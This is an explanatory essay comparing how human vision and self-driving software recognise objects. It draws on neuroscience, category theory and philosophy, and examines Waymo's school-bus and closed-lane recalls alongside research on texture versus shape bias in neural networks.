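# How machines and people perceive objects, and what the difference means for self-driving cars

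## How people and driving software come to recognise an object

Object recognition means identifying what kind of thing an object is from sensory or sensor data. People do it all day, mostly without effort. Since the early 2010s, the best object recognition software has consisted of neural networks, large mathematical functions whose internal numbers (the weights) come from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. Self-driving cars depend on these networks to recognise pedestrians, vehicles and signs. Some of these cars, including the robotaxis of the American company Waymo, now carry passengers without a human driver.

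At dusk, a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb between two parked cars, about thirty metres ahead of an approaching car. This scene is enough to compare how a person and driving software would each recognise her if they were driving.

### In the driver's head

Light from the woman forms an image on the retina, the sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. Cones, the cells that give colour and fine detail, need good light and are concentrated in the fovea, a central pit that covers about two degrees of the view, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. Rods work in dim light and lie outside the centre of the fovea. So the driver probably first sees the woman as a coarse, moving shape off to one side, and the driver's eyes then jump to bring the fovea onto her. In natural viewing, each look lasts about 200–250 milliseconds before the eyes jump again, according to *Deep Neural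 Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*.

Signals from the retina reach the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain, then run forward through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. Vision scientists call this route the ventral stream. Each cell along it responds only to one patch of the view, its receptive field, and these patches get larger from one area to the next. Cells early in the stream respond to things like an edge at a particular spot. In the inferior temporal cortex, a person produces a different pattern of activity from a dustbin, and that pattern stays fairly stable when the person moves, turns or comes closer.

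Most timings for this route come from magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the skull while a volunteer looks at pictures. Researchers train an algorithm on the recordings and find how soon it can tell which picture the volunteer saw. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* (Wardle and Baker, 2020) collects the results. Object identity becomes decodable in under 100 milliseconds. The whole-brain signal best matches activity in V1 at 101 milliseconds, and activity in the ventral temporal cortex, near the end of the route, at 132. Objects begin to be grouped by real-world size and by whether they are alive at around 150 milliseconds. When the picture of the object is degraded, the surrounding scene helps the brain tell whether the object is alive, but only at about 320 milliseconds. That late contribution may matter a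 good deal when the object is a dim upright shape at a kerb.

Behaviour is nearly as quick. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* notes that people can report an animal in a photograph as early as about 250 milliseconds after it appears, and that their eyes can move selectively towards a target after only 100–120 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels three and a half metres in 250 milliseconds. The timings come from laboratory volunteers who were waiting for a picture, and a decodable signal in the cortex does not mean that a driver has noticed someone.

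The speed suggests that much of the work happens in one forward pass, with each area passing its result to the next and no feedback. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* argues that this pass produces at least a crude categorisation within 150 milliseconds. But the visual system also has connections running backwards between areas and sideways within them, and researchers still disagree about how much these contribute to a first glance. The evidence for the forward pass comes partly from experiments with very fast picture streams, in which people can spot a target at 13 milliseconds per picture. Each new picture should stop any further processing of the last one. But when one experiment replaced the ordinary photographs in the stream with patterns that interfere more strongly with that further processing, performance at 13 milliseconds fell to chance.

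To address the dispute, Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, built networks of both kinds and gave them the same task as 36 people. Forward processing alone was enough to do the task. But only networks with sideways connections, which carried information from one moment to the next, improved as people did when each picture stayed up longer.

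Two findings are relevant to the woman at the kerb, who is partly hidden by parked cars. *Beyond core object recognition* found that unhidden objects were decodable from 79 milliseconds, with a peak at 140. For partly hidden objects, Wardle and Baker report a much later peak, which a network with feedback connections could partly reproduce. *Feed-forward visual processing suffices for coarse localization* concludes that the forward pass gives an object's rough location, but that locating it precisely in a demanding scene requires feedback. A driver needs to know which side of the kerb the woman is on, so the forward pass alone is probably not enough.

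### In the car's sensors and software

An automated car may carry three main kinds of sensor. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures three-dimensional shape by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar tracks velocity and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, which matters at dusk because a camera depends on the available light. Headlights help mostly with reflective objects such as road signs. Miller points out in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that a pedestrian in dark clothes is hard for a camera to detect.

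Tesla relies on cameras. According to Miller, the company reasons that people drive with eyes and a brain, so a car with enough cameras and computing power should be able to drive too. Miller replies that human eyes have abilities that cameras lack, including those that rods provide. The analogy also does not show that the computer does what the brain does, which is the harder part to match.

Traditional driving software divides the job into stages. Detection locates an object, usually by drawing a box around it. Classification gives the box a category, here "pedestrian". Tracking links the box to those in earlier frames, so that the software represents one woman with a speed and a heading instead of a series of unrelated pedestrians. Prediction estimates where she will be over the next few seconds, and planning computes a path and speed for the car. An error in one stage affects later ones.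 If the software classifies the woman as a dustbin, for example, it will predict that she stays still. Some systems also keep a grid that marks space as occupied without identifying what occupies it, so they can still register an obstacle they have mislabelled.

### Labels and scores

Driving software learns to classify objects from labelled examples. Developers choose a list of categories, and people, or increasingly other software (Waymo uses automatic labellers), label the objects in a very large number of recorded scenes. The network takes in an image and outputs a number for each category. A formula called the loss compares these numbers with the correct label, and the training procedure slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. After many millions of these adjustments, the network labels most images correctly, including new ones if they resemble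 those in the training set.

The network in *On the Road with 16 Neurons* (Plebe and Da Lio, 2020), for example, has a fixed list of two concepts, cars and lanes, and was trained on road scenes in which both were labelled. For each concept, it outputs a 256 by 256 grid of values, each the estimated probability that a point in the image belongs to that concept. A threshold then turns each value into a yes or a no. The woman in the dark coat can appear in the input image, but the network has no output for people. Commercial systems have longer lists, but those are also limited.

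Many classifiers turn their raw outputs into scores with a function called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw output for category $i$, and the sum runs over all the categories. If the categories are pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, and their raw outputs are 4, 1 and 0, the score for "pedestrian" is 0.94. If the raw outputs are instead −6, −9 and −10, the evidence for every category is far weaker, but the score for "pedestrian" is still 0.94 because it depends only on the differences between the outputs. The three scores must also add up to one, even when the object belongs to none of the three categories.

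A score of 0.94 can be read as roughly a 94 per cent chance that the object ahead is a pedestrian only if developers have checked the scores against outcomes and found that about 94 in every 100 objects with this score were pedestrians. Even then, the match holds only for scenes like those in the check. Training pushes scores upwards because the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score on the correct label. This loss is 0.06 for a score of 0.94 and falls to zero only at a score of 1, so training keeps adjusting the weights to raise the score long after the label is right. Developers also have to choose the threshold, since a low one makes the car brake for shadows and a high one makes it miss some pedestrians.

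Driving software mostly uses two kinds of neural network to recognise objects. A convolutional network passes small filters over local patches of the image and combines the results layer by layer, from edges to parts to whole objects. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, at every layer, computes how each patch relates to all the others. Newer driving systems mostly use transformers.

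### Merging the stages

When driving software is built in separate stages, engineers have to decide what information passes between them. An early system might have recorded a vehicle's type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on, and discarded everything else. End-to-end systems avoid this choice by training everything together, from the sensor data to the car's path, so that training adjusts the weights throughout the system to reduce errors in the path. In Understanding AI's article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a Waymo researcher points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, so a system with distinct parts can still be end-to-end.

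Waymo's system is of this kind. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs a set of objects, together with learned numerical descriptions of the scene. A vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text, handles rare situations in which meaning matters more than geometry. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path for the car, which a separate layer then checks. The fast encoder handles the woman at the kerb, because Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space. The car also runs a smaller network, which Waymo trains to reproduce the behaviour of a much larger one.

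Other developers have gone further towards a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, and reports Waymo's claim that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion and has not published the comparison behind it. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, a safety dossier for European regulators, describes eight cameras feeding a neural network that imitates good human driving. Understanding AI suggests that both camps exaggerate the contrast, and notes that Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly unified model includes a "safety expert sub-system". The chipmaker NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA is openly a hybrid, with an end-to-end network for ordinary driving and a conventional safety system running in parallel.

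NVIDIA's research model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what it will do and why, and then generates a path for roughly the next six seconds. In the company's simulations, the car left the road 35 per cent less often than with a version that produced only a path, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. On the road, the whole computation took 99 milliseconds. That is close to the time at which object identity shows up in the human cortex, but the model's figure also includes planning the path. The developers had to train the model specifically to make its explanations agree with its driving, so the explanations can fail to match what the car does. In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) released a successor with 32 billion weights, meant for developing robotaxis.

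### Who is driving

Whether a person must watch the road depends on the car's level of automation, not on which of these designs it uses. The standards body SAE International maintains a scale of these levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver supervises throughout. This is driver assistance, and it includes both the Mercedes system and the product that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). From Level 3 upwards the car has an automated driving system, which does the whole driving task under stated conditions. A Level 3 driver may look away but must take over on request, as Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues explain in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*. At Level 4, where Waymo operates, the system doesn't need a person to take over within its conditions, and Level 5 would remove the conditions.

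Tesla stresses that the automation level indicates who is responsible, not how capable the technology is, which is a fair reading of the standard. If a Level 2 car fails to detect the woman but its driver brakes in time, no crash is recorded. Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its collision figures, so those figures measure the combined performance of the driver and the network.

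### Three questions

Suppose both cars stop for the woman. Saying that both recognised her conflates three separate claims.

One question is whether a person and the software assign the same categories when given the same scenes. Tests can partly answer this by counting how often their answers match.

Another question is whether people and software recognise objects by the same process, which accuracy alone cannot show. Wardle and Baker warn that very different patterns of response can produce the same accuracy. Similarities in design do not settle the question either. The early layers of image networks correlate with early visual areas in the brain, and the later layers with later areas, but two correlations of equal size can reflect different parts of the processing. Waymo calls its two encoders "thinking fast" and "thinking slow", terms from human psychology, but the names are not evidence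 that the encoders work as human thinking does.

The last question is whether the software experiences anything. The driver presumably does, because there is something it is like to see the woman suddenly there in the road, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Giving the same answer as the driver, or even reaching it by the same process, would not by itself show that the software has this too. Human vision already gives a reason to keep the questions separate. According to *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, the first pass through the visual system can yield a rough category without leading directly to conscious perception, and some theories of consciousness link experience to the feedback that follows.

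## What it takes to put an object in a category

A driver and a car that both stop for a woman at the kerb seem to have put her in the same category, "pedestrian", but whether they have depends on what a category is. Loosely, it is a class of things that someone treats as the same kind, though psychologists disagree about how people decide what belongs in one. Their disagreement hardly matters for a woman walking across a road, but it matters more for a child in a dinosaur costume or a person pushing a bicycle, like the woman an Uber test vehicle killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

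### Definitions, prototypes, exemplars and theories

On the oldest account, each category has a set of conditions that all its members meet and nothing else does, so there are no borderline members. If a pedestrian is a person travelling on foot, then someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and so is the child in the costume. But people have rarely managed to define everyday categories in this way. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games, such as board games, ball games and solitaire, have overlapping similarities but no one feature in common. Defining a pedestrian as a person travelling on foot leaves out a person in a wheelchair, and may or may not include a child pushing a scooter along with one leg.

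In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected evidence that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. When she had volunteers rate examples of vehicles, they put cars and trucks near the top and lifts at the bottom. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis then found that the highly rated items shared more attributes with the rest of the category. According to prototype theories, this is because people compare a new object with a summary of what the category's members are typically like. A person pushing a bicycle would partly match the summaries for both pedestrians and cyclists, so people should hesitate and sometimes disagree. The child in the costume, who has a tail and no visible face, should be even harder to categorize.

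A category can have an exact definition even if people rate some members as better examples than others. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman showed in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they agree that a number is either odd or not. Someone may know the exact rule and still use a rough summary of the category to find likely members quickly.

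In experiments published in 1976, Rosch and her colleagues also found that people usually named pictures at a middle level of detail, which she called the basic level. The basic-level word "car" is much more informative than "vehicle", while "two-door car" adds little to "car". The basic level was also the most general level at which members of a category had similar overall shapes. "School bus" lies below the basic level, where neighbouring categories share most of their attributes and are harder to tell apart. Drivers in America nonetheless have a legal duty towards school buses that they do not have towards city buses.

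Exemplar theories do without the summary. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people store individual examples and compare a new object with all of them. In Robert Nosofsky's later version, the probability that someone answers "pedestrian" to an object $x$ is

$$P(\text{pedestrian}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{pedestrians}} e^{-c\,d(x,j)}}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{all examples}} e^{-c\,d(x,k)}}$$

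Here $d$ is how different $x$ is from a remembered example, and $c$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades as that difference grows. Suppose a driver remembers ten ordinary pedestrians, each at a distance of 2 from the person pushing the bicycle, and five cyclists, each at a distance of 1. With $c=1$, the probability of "pedestrian" is 0.42. If the driver also remembers two people pushing bicycles, each at a distance of 0.5, the probability rises to 0.58. An average over all the remembered pedestrians would change much less. On this account, a few relevant memories can settle a hard case, so anyone who has seen children in costumes on Halloween can easily categorize another one.

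Prototype and exemplar theories both rely on similarity, which sometimes gives the wrong answer. In a study published in 1989, Lance Rips asked people about a round object whose size was between that of a coin and that of a pizza. They judged it more similar to the coin but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because pizzas come in many sizes and coins do not.

Results like this fit the view that people categorize things using theories of what they are and why they behave as they do. Gregory Murphy and Medin argued for this view in 1985 with the example of a man who jumps into a swimming pool in his clothes. An onlooker may well classify him as drunk, although nobody would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people. Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. The youngest tended to call it a skunk, while older children insisted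 that it was still a raccoon. By the same reasoning, the child in the dinosaur costume is still a child. People also use these theories to anticipate what comes next. The child may not see well out of the costume, and the person pushing the bicycle could get on it and speed up.

The weakness of this account is that it is vague about what counts as a theory. Leonid Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people became less confident that they understood everyday devices after trying to explain how the devices worked, so the theories behind many categories probably lack detail.

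### What a trained classifier resembles

A classifier has something in common with several of these accounts. In the last layer of a typical network, the raw output for category $i$ is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

where $h$ is a list of numbers that the network has computed from the image, $w_i$ is a list of weights for that category, and $b_i$ is a constant. The better $h$ lines up with $w_i$, the higher the output. So $w_i$ works rather like a prototype, one summary per category. But it summarises features that emerged in training, not ones that a person would list, and the earlier layers can bring very different-looking pedestrians to similar values of $h$.

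Neural networks also partly resemble exemplar models, which categorise an object by comparing it with remembered examples. A network does not keep its training images, but its output for an unusual object depends heavily on whether training included similar ones. A network can also be used to classify pictures by looking up stored examples. In 2021 researchers at Facebook trained DINO, a vision transformer, without labels. They then compared each new picture with its nearest labelled neighbours and classified 78.3 per cent of a standard test set correctly, nearly as many as with a last layer trained for the task.

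The people who label the training data supply the definitions of its categories. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, has written rules that tell labellers to separate "person" from "rider" by imagining the human moving one metre. Someone who would walk is a person, and this includes someone pushing a bicycle. The rule depends on what somebody would do, so it is closer to a theory than to a list of visible features. The network receives only the picture and the resulting label, so training favours whatever visible patterns best predict the label. Those patterns will usually give the same answer as the rule, but they might not in cases that labellers seldom met.

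A plain classifier has no part that clearly corresponds to a theory. Its "pedestrian" label doesn't indicate that the person might get on a bicycle, so a separate prediction stage has to supply that possibility. Vision-language models are a less clear case, because their training text contains many explanations of what things are for.

### Concepts and affordances

Psychologists mostly take it for granted that there is an object to classify. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), asked what it takes to know an object at all. He answered that it takes both intuitions, which people have through the senses and which present particular things directly, and concepts, which they have through the understanding and which can apply to many things. As he put it, "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." A concept, for Kant, is a rule for combining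 what the senses deliver. The concept of a dog, for example, is a rule for picturing a four-footed animal in general, rather than a picture of any one dog.

Kant's intuitions correspond only loosely to sensor data, his concepts to the list of categories, and his rule to the trained network. He thought that we use concepts to make judgments, so someone who judges that this is a dog can also infer that it is an animal, give reasons, and take the judgment back. A self-driving car uses a pedestrian score of 0.94 in planning, but the classifier draws no such inferences from it. Kant also required that the combined perceptions belong to a single subject who could attach "I think" to each of them. His readers still disagree about whether an intuition can present a particular thing before any concept applies. The grid that marks space as occupied without identifying what occupies it is a crude engineering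 version of that possibility.

The psychologist James Gibson went further and denied that perception requires categories. He argued that people see affordances, the actions that a thing makes possible for a particular animal. A knee-high surface lets a person sit, and a gap between parked cars lets a cyclist through but not a lorry. "To perceive an affordance is not to classify an object," he wrote in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). He had applied a similar idea to driving in a 1938 paper with Laurence Crooks, which described drivers as seeing a "field of safe travel", a tongue-shaped area ahead of the car made up of the paths it can take without hitting anything. Obstacles cut into the field. The driver steers to stay inside it and brakes when it becomes too short for the car to stop in.

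Gibson's account works well for the hard cases up to a point, because a driver can see that a costumed child blocks the way without identifying it. It works less well for a stopped school bus, because the road beside the bus affords driving and only a law forbids it. Gibson did allow for conventions. He wrote that, for someone who lives in a community with a postal system, a postbox affords posting a letter. But seeing that affordance takes knowledge of the postal system, so it is hard to say how it differs from putting the box in a category.

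### Smith on reckoning and judgment

The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a stronger claim, that machines do not take the world to contain objects at all. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes the main steps of his argument from his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith called what machines do "reckoning", meaning calculation, however powerful. He contrasted it with judgment, which he described as dispassionate thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

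His argument starts from the premise that the world does not come already divided into objects. Intelligent creatures divide it themselves, in ways that suit their projects, and he called this registering the world. The best reply is that some divisions are physical. The woman's body moves as one piece whoever is looking, and DINO's internal activity traced the outlines of objects that nobody had labelled. This reply works well for bodies but poorly for things like closed lanes, which exist only because people have agreed to treat a stretch of road in a certain way.

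Smith also argued that to register an object as an object, a system must be able to tell appearance from reality, so that there is a difference, for the system, between being right and being wrong. Driving software does something like this when it compares a predicted position with the next sensor reading, or when it uses lidar data to determine that a pedestrian in the camera image is a reflection in a shop window. Smith could answer that these checks only compare one representation with another, whereas he required commitment to "the world as world". But a brain can also check its signals only against other signals, so he needs another way to distinguish people from machines.

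Smith argues that a system must care in order to put an object in a category. The difference between right and wrong must "matter, to it". Even a bored driver has a stake in being right about the road, so a bored driver who recognises a bus is not a clear counterexample. A better objection is that good judgment may require caring but categorisation does not. Software that assigns an enormous penalty to hitting a person will also behave, in many situations, as if the person mattered to it. Whether that is enough depends on whether "mattering" describes behaviour or something behind it.

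Smith also thought that nothing can take an object to be an object until it takes itself to be a knower. This seems too strong a condition on recognition. A dog that waits for a ball to roll out from under a sofa appears to treat the ball as an object, and few people would say the dog sees itself as a knower. Smith could restrict the condition to a richer, human way of registering objects, but then a machine might fail it and still recognise as much as a dog does.

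The remaining premise is that nothing matters to the machines people have built so far. Engineers set the penalty that a car's software assigns to hitting a pedestrian, and on this view the collision matters to them and to the pedestrian, but not to the car. Mitchell agrees that today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake, though she calls this her view. The best reply is to ask for evidence. The premise is plausible but hard to establish without a test that a machine could pass or fail, and Mitchell does not propose one.

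If all the premises hold, driving software does not register objects as objects, but that does not imply that it mislabels them more often than people do. Smith's practical fear was that people would rely on reckoning in situations that require judgment, which could go wrong even if the software labeled every object correctly.

### Categories that the law creates

Some categories depend on purpose and hardly at all on looks. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories such as "things to save from a burning house", whose members have little else in common. Many categories that matter in traffic are similar. In Germany, someone who pushes a bicycle over a pedestrian crossing counts as being on foot and has priority over cars, while someone who rides over it does not.

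Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, propose basing a self-driving car's object categories on the behaviour the law requires towards each one. They went through the German road traffic regulations and listed what a driver must do and which objects each duty involves. For example, the rule on letting pedestrians cross at a crossing creates a duty towards pedestrians, and to follow it the car must also perceive the crossing and the carriageway. They put objects with exactly the same duties into one category, whatever the objects look like. The categories form a tree, with objects that create no duties at the root and more duties at each step down. If a category could go in more than one place, they use the official penalties for breaking the duties to choose.

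Mori and colleagues drew 39 categories from the law, then added six based on how severe and how likely a collision would be, since pedestrians need more protection than people in cars and animals may move erratically. Because trees and walls can share a legal category, the researchers also added everyday labels that human labellers and networks can use more easily. That brought the total to well over 100. In the driving datasets they reviewed, the most detailed lists had 23 categories for object detection and 66 for labelling every part of an image.

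This method also helps with objects that never appeared in the training data, because software that cannot name an object on the road may still be able to work out which duties apply. The method also shows which errors matter. Mistaking a tree for a pole is probably harmless, but mistaking a child for a dog is worse than the reverse, and ordinary accuracy scores do not reflect the difference. Mori and colleagues looked for legal categories that unsure software could safely use in place of another and found only two cases. Most other confusions led directly to a broken rule.

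Mori and colleagues applied their proposal to one country's law but did not test whether their categories improve driving. They also left out most relations between objects and any attribute that changes over time, such as whether a light is flashing, but a car needs both kinds of information to categorize a stopped school bus.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. The requirement applies only while the bus is signaling, so a car that has correctly identified a school bus must still work out what the bus is doing and what the law requires at that moment.

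In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA said the car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, passed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it past the stop arm. Waymo replied that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

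If so, this was at least partly a failure to recognise the situation, because the most direct evidence never reached the cameras. But the car passed the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children where the bus driver can see them. Someone who knows why a school bus stops could have worked out from the bar and the children that the bus was unloading.

Waymo gave a different explanation for the wider pattern in its public defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In December 2025 it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars had stopped, or begun to stop, for buses with active signals and then moved off too early. Waymo had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users'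 intentions. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

By Waymo's account, the software identified the bus but applied the wrong duty to it, so the failure was mainly in deciding what to do. A category derived from behaviour would not have prevented this, because "do not impede" and "remain stopped" both apply to a school bus, and something still has to rank them. Smith's distinction would lead one to expect this kind of failure, in which the software gets the label right but misses its significance. Waymo also reports that the rule about priority vehicles had caused no such behaviour before the new release, which points to a plainer explanation, that an engineering change had an unforeseen effect.

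Waymo counted 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. On 17 November it finished installing a fix that made staying stopped for the bus the higher priority, but the violations continued. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 illegal passes and Atlanta's schools had documented nine.

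One of the Austin incidents had a very different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction. Children were boarding, red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

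The car's software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed in all.

Here the software's first response was correct, and the human's answer was wrong. The question also covered both the kind of vehicle and the state of its signals, so a "No" could have denied either one. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its report does not establish what the assistant could see. Blaming the assistant alone would be unfair in any case, because Waymo decided how much weight to give a human's label when it chose to let one remote answer send the car past an extended stop arm. The incident also weakens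 any simple contrast between machines that reckon and people who judge. The assistant and the drivers of the other five vehicles presumably cared about children, but that did not protect the bus's passengers from passing traffic.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix. This shows that the fix did not end the incidents, but not that they became more frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the fix and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. NHTSA also wants the query to establish what caused the later incidents, and the January incident suggests that there may be more than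 one cause. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging if correct, although a car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches it, and schools close for the summer.

### Closed motorway lanes

A closed lane is an even clearer example of a category that people create. The tarmac hasn't changed, and the lane is closed because someone with the authority to close it has put out signs and cones. Software could detect every cone but fail to represent the row as a boundary, and so steer between two of them. A human driver who knows that cones usually mean workers ahead has a reason not to drive through the gap.

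Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) documents the company's first recall over this, which covered 3,871 vehicles. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo reports that the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, or both.

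To address both problems, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. The last change seems especially sensible because it lets a car respond to a possible closure before the software has assigned a category. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

It did not prevent eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, or three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In another case, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the hard shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its motorways, calling the incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide. Its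 new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including those with its newer, sixth-generation system. Waymo filed a separate recall the same day over officers directing traffic by hand.

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and is still working on a permanent remedy. That description does not establish whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them but gave them too little weight. The first fault would call for better training data or sensing, and the second for a change in how the software sets priorities.

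## Whether machines recognise objects by their shape

A driver and a neural network can both identify a bus but rely on different evidence. Most drivers would recognise a bus covered in a photograph of a forest, because it would still be shaped like a bus. Since about 2016, researchers have tested whether neural networks depend on shape in the same way. Their findings have differed, partly because "shape" can mean several things.

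### What counts as shape

The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed in 1987 that people recognise an object by identifying its simple solid parts, such as cylinders, bricks and cones, and how they fit together. A mug and a bucket both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, but the handle is attached to the side of the mug and goes over the top of the bucket. He argued that people identify the parts from features that rarely change with viewpoint. For example, a straight edge looks straight from almost anywhere, whereas its apparent length changes as the viewer moves.

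Young children seem to rely on shape when they learn words. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds a small object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. The children mostly picked objects of the same shape, even when those were much larger or had a different texture. Adults did so even more consistently.

A silhouette preserves only an object's outline. A local contour is a short stretch of edge on or inside the outline, such as the curve of a wheel arch. The overall arrangement is how the parts are positioned relative to one another, such as a pedestrian's head above the shoulders and trunk above the legs. Cutting a photograph into large tiles and shuffling them destroys this arrangement but leaves many local contours intact. Texture is a pattern that looks much the same throughout, such as fur or brickwork. Bottles packed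 side by side also count as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, so the boundary between texture and local contour is blurry.

### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another in a single image, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. This design is known as cue conflict. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. To combine a photograph with a texture, a style-transfer algorithm adjusted a new image until its larger structures matched the photograph and the statistics of its small patterns matched the texture, using a trained network to measure both.

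The researchers made 1,280 of these images. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly, so a network that missed the cat could not have done so simply because it was unable to recognise cats. The networks were convolutional and had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Across the study's nine experiments, 97 human volunteers took part in a laboratory. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise meant to limit feedback processing in the brain. The volunteers then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers gave them instructions that favoured neither cue and told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

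When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the figure was 22.1 per cent, and for the other three networks it ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks relied on texture because ImageNet does not require much sensitivity to shape. A network that can only analyse patches nine pixels across still has the correct label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. To test their suspicion, they repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a guide to the category, and trained ResNet-50 on the result. The share of its answers that matched shape rather than texture rose from 22 to 81 per cent, so the convolutional design does not force a network to rely on texture. Training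 on both the repainted and the original photographs also improved the score on a standard test of object detection from 70.7 to 75.1.

### What the score leaves out

The share of shape answers has become a standard measure, the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match each cue. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images and gives 200 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 500 that match neither. Its shape bias is 200/500, or 0.4, because the 500 other answers are left out of the score. A much better network with 400 shape answers and 600 texture answers would also score 0.4. If the first network got worse at textures and gave only 50 texture answers, with the same 200 shape answers, its score would double to 0.8 and it would look far more human, although it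 was no better at recognising shapes.

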